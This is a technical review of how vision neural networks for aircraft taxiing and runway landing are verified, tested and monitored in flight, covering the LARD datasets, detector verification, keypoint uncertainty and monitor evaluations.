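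A more relevant measure is how closely the generator can reproduce each recorded image. Sydney Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image nearest to each of the 10,000 recorded ones. Even in the worst case, the two images differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator covers its training images. Repeating the test with images from another day, or from a real camera, would show how much it leaves out.

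Geng and colleagues instead compare the controller's actions on generated images with its actions on real ones. In one of their control exercises, a generator trained only to match the images had a low image error, but the simulated path still differed from the real one by 3.05 per cent of the range of states. When they also penalised differences in the controller's actions during training, the path difference fell to 0.07 per cent, although the image error rose slightly. Matching the controller's behaviour is therefore a better target than matching pixels. But the generator is fitted to one network, so developers would have to check it again, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the network changed.

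Geometry can replace the learned generator when the camera views a flat marking of known shape. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts a corner 20 metres ahead by 5 pixels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) builds a generator from such equations, with no training, and uses it to train networks with a guaranteed limit on their position error. The guarantee holds only if the whole marking is visible and the black-and-white image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount. The method therefore suits markings such as runway numbers better than a centre line that runs out of the picture. An applicant would still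 have to show that shadows and worn paint stay within the permitted difference.

For models based on error rates, statistics can measure how well the model fits a new place. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first prove a safety probability for every combination of error rates within certain ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely its true error rates are to lie within those ranges. Suppose a proof for TaxiNet allowed the network to misreport between 2 and 6 per cent of images from some state, and it misreported 9 out of 200 at a new airport. The measured rate of 4.5 per cent is within the range, but if every rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is only about a 76 per cent chance that the true rate is too. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial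 navigation task and a simulated car. For taxiing, developers would need images with known positions from each new airport, and more images whenever the light or the markings changed enough to affect the network.

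## What can be proved about runway detectors

Unlike a taxiing aircraft, a landing aircraft must first find the runway, which is only a few pixels wide in the camera image from six kilometres away. Developers use object detectors for this task, but researchers have so far verified such networks only on images much smaller than a landing system needs.

### From an image to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage landing system modelled on one from the company Daedalean. A detector draws a bounding box around the runway. A second network takes the part of the image inside the box and locates keypoints, typically the runway's four corners. A conventional program then computes the aircraft's position and orientation from the keypoints.

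The third stage can turn a small error in a keypoint's position into a large error in distance. A runway W metres wide appears fW/Z pixels wide from Z metres away. For an image 1024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the focal length f is about 887 pixels. If a 45-metre runway appears 20 pixels wide, it is about 2,000 metres away. If the network places a corner one pixel too far out, the width becomes 21 pixels and the computed distance drops to 1,900 metres. More keypoints reduce this error but do not remove it.

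### The LARD datasets

Few public images show runways from a landing aircraft, so Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) generated most of the images in their *LARD* dataset with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. Their software labels the runway corners in these images automatically from geographic coordinates. They also added about 100 frames from real landing videos, which they labelled by hand.

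The operational design domain is defined mainly by an approach cone, the set of positions and orientations an aircraft can have during a normal landing. Bougacha and colleagues revised the cone for the second version because the first version allowed unrealistic approaches.

| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 150 m to 5.6 km | 280 m to 6 km |
| Sideways angle from the centre line | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
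| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Sources | Google Earth Studio, real videos | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Images | About 16,700 | About 110,000 |
| Image size in pixels | 2448 × 2648 | 1024 × 1024 |

Both versions assume good weather and a runway with the usual striped marking at its start. The first also assumes the aircraft is approaching only one runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. The second covers 260 large airports, most of them with several runways.

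The five sources give slightly different positions for the same runway, and an error of a few metres makes a corner label useless. Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates with a separate detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images of runway markings. The dataset's labels therefore depend partly on another neural network, and an applicant who used them as evidence would need to check a sample independently.

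Bougacha and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector on half of the airports and tested it on the other half. They scored it by average precision, which combines the share of runways found with the share of boxes that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 0.967 when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and 0.812 when it needed at least 0.75. The detector also produced 80,002 boxes for 53,610 runways inside the approach cone. Even allowing for the runways it found just outside the cone, at least 21,760 boxes were surplus. Average precision mostly does not reflect this surplus, because it ranks the boxes by confidence and wrong ones near the bottom barely lower the score.

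Scores also fell when the test images came from a different source than the training images. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane but poorly on the other four sources. Among detectors trained on a single source, the one trained on Google Earth did best on the others. Training on all five sources gave the best average score. The X-Plane result is another reason to be cautious about the TaxiNet evidence, most of which comes from that simulator.

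All the images behind these scores are synthetic, so the drop between simulators does not show how large the drop from synthetic to real images would be. The first LARD dataset includes a test designed to measure this, in which developers train on synthetic images of certain runways and test on real footage of the same runways.

### Why detectors are harder to verify than classifiers

A classifier gives one score per class, and local robustness only requires the same class to keep the highest score. A detector outputs many boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence. It discards boxes with low confidence and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and removes others that largely overlap it. If two largely overlapping boxes have confidences of 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and the reported box switches from one to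 the other.

Measuring success by IoU adds a further difficulty, because IoU is a ratio of two areas and most verifiers handle properties that are linear in the network's outputs. Suppose the correct box is 10 by 10 pixels and the detector reports a box of the same size, shifted 2 pixels to the right. The boxes overlap in 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If the verifier can establish only that the shift is between 1 and 3 pixels, the guaranteed IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, the value for a shift of 3.

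### Guaranteed limits on the overlap

A real verifier computes a separate range for each edge of the box rather than a shift. In the example, the correct edges are at 0 and 10, so the reported left edge lies between 1 and 3 and the right edge between 11 and 13. Ordinary interval arithmetic then gives an overlap of 70 to 90 pixels and a reported box of 80 to 120 pixels. The combined area is at most 100 + 120 − 70 = 150, so the lower limit on the IoU is 70/150, or 0.47. This limit is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest overlap, which requires the left edge to be at 3, with the largest box, which requires it to be at 1.

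Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, compute the exact limit instead. They prove that moving any edge closer to its correct position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check. In the example, the worst box runs from 3 to 13 and has an IoU of 0.54. If a detection counts as correct when its IoU is at least 0.5, the exact method proves the property, but ordinary interval arithmetic does not.

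Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on 40 synthetic LARD images of one Reykjavík airport, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. They used existing bound-propagation tools to compute the ranges of the edges. The network is small for a detector. Going by its published layout, though, it has about 900,000 ReLU units, 3,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Cohen and colleagues report that the exact limits performed better than the simple ones.

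They considered three kinds of change: independent noise of up to 0.002 in every pixel value, a uniform change in brightness of up to 0.02, and a change in contrast of up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is at most about half of one brightness level. The brightness change is at most about five levels, which is small compared with the change a passing cloud causes.

Unlike local robustness, this property compares the predicted box with the correct one, so a proof also establishes that the detector was right about the original image. But the same error in pixels lowers the IoU much more for a distant runway, because it looks smaller. The runways in the 40 images cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If the boxes were square, shifting the smallest by 1.5 pixels both horizontally and vertically would reduce its IoU to about 0.5. The largest could shift by almost 5 pixels in both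 directions before its IoU fell that low.

The network also returns a single box with no confidence, which avoids the hardest part of detection, choosing among candidate boxes. For a detector with many candidates, the proof assumes that the same one always has the highest confidence. Without that assumption, the verifier would also have to bound the confidences and check every candidate that could have the highest one.

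IoU may not be the best requirement either. The second stage of the landing system receives only the part of the image inside the box, so a box that cuts off the near end of the runway does more harm than one that is slightly too large. A box can have an IoU of 0.8 while covering only 80 per cent of the runway's own box and leaving out two corners. A requirement that the box contain the whole runway and extend no more than a set distance beyond it would suit the second stage better. It would also be linear in the coordinates, so ordinary verifiers could check it.

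### Keypoints that must not move

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, by Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, analyses a Boeing network that locates 16 keypoints, four at the runway's corners and 12 at the corners of painted markings. The network has 75 layers and about two million weights, and takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels, reduced from 4000 by 3096. For each keypoint, it produces a map with a score for every pixel, and the pixel with the highest score is taken as the keypoint's location.

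The group extended Venus, the verifier that Imperial and Boeing had used for the obstacle recogniser. The property is strict, because none of the 16 keypoints may move by even one pixel. They checked 20 random images, with three hours per query.

| Change to the image | Largest amount | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
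| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The results for brightness are the most useful. Venus proved the property for 16 of the 20 images under a brightness change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 13 brightness levels, which could easily happen in practice. All 120 queries about brightness and contrast ended with a definite answer, probably because each such change is a single number, whereas noise consists of 12,544 numbers.

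The 40 proofs for noise are of little use because, for most pixels, they cover little more than the original image. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a change of 10⁻¹³ to any pixel that is not almost completely black, and also a change of 10⁻⁸ to brighter pixels. With noise of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, Venus proved nothing and found eight counterexamples.

Noise was easier to handle when it affected only part of the image. When only the pixels in patches around the keypoints could change, by up to 0.01, the network was robust on every image with patches of size 2 but on none with patches of size 64.

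Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to introduce errors into the position estimate. This is plausible, but the property does not measure how large those errors are. A counterexample can be one keypoint moving by one pixel, which might hardly matter if the other 15 stay in place, or a keypoint jumping to the far end of the runway, which could be dangerous.

A requirement that allows small errors would be more practical. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) checks whether keypoint errors in pictures of an aeroplane stay within set limits when up to four patches of the image are changed to imitate objects blocking the view. Its method proved this for more images than an earlier method did, but the share of images proved fell with tighter limits. When the patches covered part of the aeroplane, the share also fell quickly as the number of patches increased.

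### Moving the camera

All the changes so far assume a fixed camera, but during an approach the camera moves and turns constantly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network against such movements directly. A homography is a formula that relates two views of the same flat surface, such as a runway.

If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a point x pixels from the centre column of the new image comes from the position

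x₀ = f (x cos ψ + f sin ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ)

in the original. The new pixel takes its value from the original pixels around that position, so its brightness is a curve that depends on ψ alone. The method encloses each curve between straight lines.

1. Sample the curve at several angles and fit lines just below and above it.
2. Work out how far the curve could cross a line between the samples. If the violation is a at one angle and b at the next, δ degrees away, and changes by at most L per degree, it cannot exceed ½(a + b + Lδ).
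3. Narrow the intervals until this limit is tight enough, then move the line outwards by that amount.
4. Pass the lines for all pixels to Venus, which checks whether any angle could change the network's answer.

For example, suppose a line is too high by 0.02 at one angle and by 0.04 at an angle 0.1 degrees away. If this error changes by at most 0.5 per degree, it is at most ½(0.02 + 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055 at any angle in between.

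Durand and colleagues applied this to a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, which might help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They shrank the LARD images to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible. They could certify only 16 per cent of the correctly classified test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and only 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree.

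These percentages are very low for such small movements. With a 60-degree field of view, turning the camera by 1 degree shifts a 32-pixel image by about half a pixel. Moving the camera sideways by 10 centimetres shifts a runway 1,000 metres away by less than 0.003 pixels, although nearby ground moves more. The network seems unlikely to change its answer that often, so loose bounds may partly explain the low percentages. In tests on other networks, the researchers allowed an error of 0.01 when computing the lines, which lets every pixel vary slightly more than the movement requires. With independent noise of that size, Venus had proved nothing about Boeing's obstacle recogniser.

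The classifier's task is also easier than deciding whether a runway is visible. Every LARD image contains a runway, so Durand and colleagues labelled the runway "not visible" if it covered less than one pixel after the image was shrunk. One pixel in the shrunken image corresponds to about 6,300 pixels in the original, where a person or a full-size detector could see the runway clearly. They also left out the difficult intermediate cases, in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. The network therefore learned to distinguish near runways from distant ones, and it still missed 26 of 187 visible runways.

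The method is more promising than these results. An engineer can compare a limit in degrees or centimetres with the aircraft's actual movements, which is impossible with a limit on pixel noise. The formula for rotation is exact for any scene, but the formula for changes of position assumes flat ground, so hills and buildings would need separate treatment.

### The YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP includes a simplified version of YOLOv2, an early YOLO object detector, built on a much smaller network. The simplified detector takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells, 845 in total. The benchmark covers general objects rather than runways.

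Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 66 of the 72 queries in 2026. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64, PyRAT proved 50, and no tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple, a basic tool, proved only eight, so most of the queries require more than a single pass of linear bounds.

This is the best success rate for a detector with many candidate boxes, but the property is weak. It requires only that at least one box still predict the same object with enough confidence. As described, it sets no minimum IoU, so that box could be badly placed. It also applies to the network's raw output, before the system removes duplicates, and does not cover false detections elsewhere in the image. The developers had trained the network to resist harmful changes, which usually makes proofs easier too.

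### The distance to a detector that could fly

In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) describe a detector that Airbus researchers now consider suitable for landing. It takes colour images of 1024 by 1024 pixels and was trained on 6,730 images from real approaches to 95 airports, by day and night and in various weather. It locates the runway's corners and also five lines, such as the runway's edges, because the near corners leave the image shortly before landing, while the lines often remain partly visible. On average, 85 per cent of the corners and 94 per cent of the lines were in view. None of the proofs about keypoints covers such lines.

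The table compares the image sizes. Its last column shows how wide a 45-metre runway would appear from 6 kilometres away if every camera had a 60-degree field of view.

| Network | Image size in pixels | Width of the runway in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility classifier (Durand and colleagues) | 32 × 32 | 0.2 |
| YOLO benchmark (Ladner and colleagues) | 52 × 52 | 0.3 |
| Keypoint network (Kouvaros and colleagues) | 112 × 112 | 0.7 |
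| Single-box detector (Cohen and colleagues) | 256 × 256 | 1.7 |
| Airbus detector (Fritsch and colleagues) | 1024 × 1024 | 6.7 |

Shrinking the image simplifies the calculation, but it also removes the distant runway that the first stage has to find. The second stage is a better candidate for proof. It receives only the part of the image around the runway, so a network with a small input could be realistic there.

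*LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to full-size detectors. As an alternative, it suggests median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. This gives statistical guarantees for image changes of limited total size and works with any network architecture, but the aircraft's computer would have to run the detector many times for every image.

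Even with faster verifiers, the number of images to check would remain a problem. The LARD 2.0 approach cone has a volume of about 480 million cubic metres. If each proof covered camera movements of up to 10 centimetres in every direction from one starting image, covering the cone would take about 60 billion images. That count assumes one runway, one kind of light and a camera that always points the same way.

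## Monitoring camera-based landing systems in flight

Formal verification cannot yet handle full-size runway detectors, so developers add run-time monitors that must recognise in flight when an estimate is unreliable. According to Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance also requires environmental conditions to be monitored during operation.

### Checking whether the runway corners fit together

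In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network that locates the four runway corners and estimates its error. For each coordinate, it outputs a most likely value and a standard deviation. The training penalises both large standard deviations and errors that are large compared with the predicted standard deviation. The penalty is therefore lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the network's typical error.

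These estimates are calibrated if, for example, the true position falls within the network's 95 per cent interval 95 per cent of the time. On 1,261 images from the LARD dataset, the stated standard deviations needed to be about 20 per cent larger to match the errors. If the errors are Gaussian, the 95 per cent intervals contain the true position only about 90 per cent of the time. The mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the type of network. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers chose the validation images at random, and many probably show the same runways as the training images.

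A network can also report high confidence in a wrong answer when an image is unfamiliar. The landing system therefore uses an adapted form of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a check from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals are consistent with a single position. The landing system tests whether the runway corners detected in the image are consistent with a single aircraft position.

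1. Compute the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four reported corners, giving uncertain corners less weight.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from there.
3. Take the difference between each calculated and reported coordinate (the residual), divide it by its standard deviation, square the result and add up all eight.
4. Reject the image if the sum exceeds a threshold.

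If the errors are Gaussian, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. Four corners give eight measured coordinates, and position and orientation together have six unknowns, so the difference is two. The probability that the sum exceeds t is then e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 23 gives about one false alarm in 100,000 images.

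A simpler case with the same threshold has three runway markings and one unknown, how far all three have shifted sideways in the image. Suppose the true shift is 3 pixels and each standard deviation is 1 pixel.

| Reported shifts | Best fit | Residuals | Sum of squares | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 2 | Accept |
| 3, 3, 9 | 5 | −2, −2, 4 | 24 | Reject |
| 3, 3, 8 | 4.7 | −1.7, −1.7, 3.3 | 16.7 | Accept |
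| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Accept |

The test detects a marking that is 6 pixels off but misses one that is 5 pixels off. It also misses the worst case, in which all three markings are wrong by the same amount and therefore agree. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect fully correlated errors.

The test also depends on good calibration. If the true standard deviations are 20 per cent larger than the network's estimates, the sum is 44 per cent too large, which raises the false alarm rate from one in 100,000 images to about one in 3,000. The system can process at least 30 images per second on a laptop, so a 90-second approach would have about one false alarm on average. If the estimates are too large, the test can miss faults. In the second row, an estimated standard deviation of 2 pixels instead of 1 would reduce the sum from 24 to 6, and the image would pass.

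To test fault detection, the researchers altered the network's predictions for their validation images to simulate a mistake they had seen it make, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The sums for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal predictions. This is good evidence that the sums can reveal large mistakes of this kind, but the researchers tested only one size of error and reported no missed-detection rate. Smaller errors move the corners less in the image and are harder to detect.

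### How wrong an accepted position can be

An applicant also needs to know how far off the position could be when a fault passes the test. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, compute such a limit, called a protection level:

PL = gλ + kσ.

Here g is the largest position error that a fault can cause per unit of residual, and λ is the residual size at which the test misses a fault with the permitted probability. The second term allows for ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position estimate and k depends on the permitted risk. In the example with three markings, g is 0.41 and σ is 0.58 pixels. With λ = 7 and k = 4.6, which are close to the values implied by the paper's settings, the limit is about 5.5 pixels. The error in the last row of the table is 6 pixels, which exceeds the limit because the calculation assumes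 that only one marking is faulty.

Bruvik and colleagues simulated an approach to a runway 50 metres wide, with 1 pixel of noise in each coordinate. At 2 kilometres, the protection level along the approach path was more than 700 metres. The sideways and vertical protection levels were between 24 and 52 metres, although the edges of the runway are only 25 metres from its centre line. Four corners are therefore not enough for a useful guarantee if the camera must also determine the aircraft's orientation. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the protection levels fell to less than 140 metres along the path, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. Adding keypoints also reduced the protection level along the path, which at 1 kilometre fell from more than 400 metres with four keypoints to about 32 metres with 20.

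These limits assume that each keypoint is faulty in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others. Bruvik and colleagues have not measured this rate, and independence is doubtful. Under these assumptions, two of the four corners would fail together in about six images in 100 million. But a network that misjudges the far end of the runway, as in the 184-metre test, gets both far corners wrong at once. If this happened in one image out of 10,000, double faults would be more than 1,000 times as common as assumed. With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method cannot give a limit for double faults.

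Airbus has tested the calibration of uncertainty estimates on real images. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty estimates to a finished runway network without changing its keypoints, so its established accuracy still applies. Their dataset contains more than a million images from real approaches, by day and night. The estimates were well calibrated for the keypoints in the image but less so for the aircraft's position. They attribute this to the position calculation, which uses a linear approximation that becomes poor at long range and treats the camera's own calibration as exact.

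The system can also discard uncertain keypoints. This improved calibration in the image, but it can conflict with the residual test. If the orientation is unknown, discarding one of four corners leaves six measurements for six unknowns, so some position and orientation will normally fit the remaining corners exactly, even if one of them is wrong.

The network failed on several images taken in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, conditions unlike its training data, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently increase. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation system using these estimates would give too much weight to unreliable positions from the camera. Calibration describes errors only on images like those used for calibration, so the system needs another way to recognise unfamiliar images.

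### Three kinds of monitor on one detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three categories and tests one monitor from each on a runway detector.

- An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is being used in its intended conditions. Theirs compares the aircraft's position and orientation, measured by other sensors, with the limits of a normal approach.
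- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Theirs measures the brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) of each image, and rejects images with extreme values.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs. Theirs records the internal values that accompany correct detections in training, draws boxes around groups of them, and rejects detections that fall outside.

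The last category also includes checks on whether outputs are consistent with known constraints, such as the residual test for runway corners.

The detector was a small YOLOv5 network trained on 6,410 LARD images and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted the detector as wrong if it missed the runway or reported an extra box. A box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to count as correct. The table gives the results per 1,000 images, and the detector was wrong on 202 of them.

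| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image appearance | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 408 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. The detector was wrong in 17.7 per cent of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without monitoring. The operating-domain and appearance monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors, while the monitor of internal values caught about twice as many as random rejection would have.

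The monitors' combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random rejections would add up in much the same way.

Comparing the operating-domain monitor with chance is a little unfair, because the monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which evidence exists, whether or not the detector is right. It would probably also reject fewer images in flight, because about a fifth of the test images came from outside the approach limits. But Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

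They then degraded the test images with fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness. The table shows some of the results, again per 1,000 images.

| Degradation | Detector errors | Caught by appearance monitor | Correct results it rejected | Caught by internal-value monitor | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Heavy fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
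| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Light noise | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Heavy noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The appearance monitor caught every error in noisy images, but only by rejecting almost all of those images, including 679 correct results per 1,000 in light noise. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the detector's errors, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it did without blur, evidently because its four measurements change little under this kind of blur.

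The monitor of internal values was the best of the three on normal images, where it caught 20 per cent of the errors. In heavy noise, when the detector failed most often, it caught only 6 per cent. It checks only the boxes that the detector reports, so it may have nothing to check if noise hides the runway completely. A missed-detection rate measured on normal images can therefore be far too low for the conditions in which the monitor matters most.

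### Reading the network's internal features

A network can also give the right answer for a bad reason, such as a colour that happens to be common around runways in the training images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) looks for such shortcuts using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

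Their network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and describes each patch with a list of 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so the researchers used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 recurring patterns, or features, in the lists. A weighted sum of at most eight features approximates each list.

They then sorted the features into content, such as runway edges, and style, such as the colours of a particular simulator. For each feature, they measured how often it occurs in images from each of four LARD 2.0 sources, then divided the standard deviation of the four frequencies by their mean. Frequencies of 9, 10, 10 and 11 per cent give 0.07, while 1, 2, 3 and 30 per cent give about 1.3. The half of the features with the lowest values, which occur most evenly across the sources, count as content.

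The researchers looked at the patches where selected features were strongest and found that the content features matched runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon. By their measure, content features made up 82 per cent of what the final layer relied on. A reviewer can inspect this kind of evidence, but it does not establish that the network is accurate. A version trained from scratch had a similar share, 80 per cent, although its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The measure also counts features that are equally strong in every patch, which cannot affect the estimated corners because the final layer only compares patches with each other.

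The researchers also built a monitor that checks which features are present in an image. It needed only 34 of the 512 features, and most of those 34 were content features. When shown one image with a runway and one without, it scored the runway image higher about 96 per cent of the time.

The images without a runway were crops that left out all four corners, so the monitor only had to recognise that the runway was missing, which is easier than finding errors in the estimated corners. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The median error was 1.9 pixels, so almost half of the test images must have errors close to or above two pixels, and a monitor that only checks whether a runway is present would accept many of them.

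According to the paper, such a network cannot yet be fully explained because its computations are too complex and entangled. The paper's method can also misclassify features. If all four image sources show clear skies, a feature that depends on clear skies will count as content. The most direct test of whether the network uses a feature is to switch the feature off and see how the output changes, but the paper leaves this for later work. An applicant would also need to specify in advance which features should count as content and show that the results stay stable when the network is retrained.

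### Where a rejection leaves the aircraft

Unlike a taxiing aircraft, which can brake when a monitor rejects the network's output, a landing aircraft has to keep flying. In Bruvik and colleagues' design, the camera system becomes unavailable when the protection level exceeds the largest tolerable error, and other instruments have to take over. The Airbus system combines the camera's position estimate with satellite navigation, the radio signals of an instrument landing system, inertial sensors and a radio altimeter, so losing the camera matters little if these other sources are working.

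Camera-based landing is most useful when satellite signals are jammed or the runway has no instrument landing system. If a monitor rejects the camera's output in those conditions, the only fallbacks could be the inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time, and the pilot's own view. Fog can block both the pilot's view and the camera's. The monitors may also lose their inputs. Dario and colleagues' operating-domain monitor assumes a position from a sensor such as GPS, so jamming could disable it just when the aircraft depends on the camera.

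The crew can abandon the approach, but a second attempt helps only if conditions improve or other guidance is available at that airport or another within reach. An applicant would have to show this for each condition that can cause a rejection, including one that begins shortly before touchdown. A single rejected image is much less serious, because the inertial sensors can track the aircraft's motion for the fraction of a second until the next image.

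## Flight tests and test statistics for a camera-based landing system

Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a rate of keypoint faults. Measuring that rate would take many real images and a statistical argument that covers images not yet recorded. The Swiss company Daedalean worked on both for a landing system it flew in Florida in 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, the flights and the argument. The FAA took part in the project and published the study, but Daedalean wrote it about its own product.

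### From camera image to guidance

The system's only external sensor was a 12.3-megapixel camera that took six images per second. Its operating limits were daylight, good visibility and a distance of 2 to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway (3.7 kilometres to 560 metres), so the evaluation did not cover touchdown. The system had the same three stages as the one Bougacha and colleagues describe for LARD 2.0: a detector network, a second network that works on a crop of the image, and a conventional program that computes the aircraft's position and orientation. Conventional software also tracked each runway from one image to the next. The second network, the runway extractor, received a 128-by-128-pixel crop and estimated six numbers describing the runway's outline, such as the point where its edges would meet at the horizon. The conventional program, called the pose converter, also needed the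 runway's width, which it took from a database. A Kalman filter then combined the result with the position expected from the aircraft's earlier motion.

Daedalean chose the runway's outline over its four corners because trees can hide a corner. A small error in a corner's position also changes the angle between the runway's edges, which strongly affects the altitude estimate.

The extractor consisted of four networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each gave an estimate and a standard deviation. The combined variance was the average of the four variances plus the variance among the four estimates. For example, if the networks estimate 10, 10, 11 and 13 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is their average, 11. Its variance is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.6.

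The detector of unfamiliar images rejected a crop when this combined uncertainty was unusually large. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on crops without a runway that the first network had wrongly picked out in flight, and reported a recall of 96.4 per cent and a precision of 98.6 per cent. Judging by how these figures change with the threshold, they mean that the detector accepted 96.4 per cent of genuine runways and that 1.4 per cent of the crops it accepted showed no runway. The test did not include runways in unfamiliar weather or light, which are probably harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

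### The W-shaped process

Daedalean developed the system using a process it had worked out with EASA in two joint studies, both called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The first ended in March 2020 and used the landing system as its example. EASA described the process as a key enabler for certifying machine learning in safety-critical applications when it published the study. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) used a system that detects other aircraft.

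Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to individual software and hardware items, then back up, verifying each level against its requirements. The new process adds a peak in the middle of the V, making it a W. Developers work down to training the network and up to verifying it, then down again to implementing it on the aircraft's computer and up to the final checks.

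| Step | What developers must show | What Daedalean did for the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | The images have accurate labels and match the conditions of operation | Labelled 200,000 real images from 14 airports and made 30,000 synthetic ones |
| Learning process management | They chose the error measures, targets and candidate designs before training | Chose measures such as median and 95th-percentile errors |
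| Model training | Others can reproduce the training, and no test images entered it | Recorded data, settings and random seeds |
| Learning process verification | The network performs as expected on test images, and they understand its worst errors | Used validation images, because it had no test set |
| Model implementation | The conversion for the aircraft's computer preserves the network's properties | Used a commercial graphics processor |
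| Inference model verification | The converted network still meets its limits on error, time and memory | Described the checks without giving figures |
| Independent data and learning verification | They used the data correctly, and the data match the requirements | Relied on its own records of which data went into each step |

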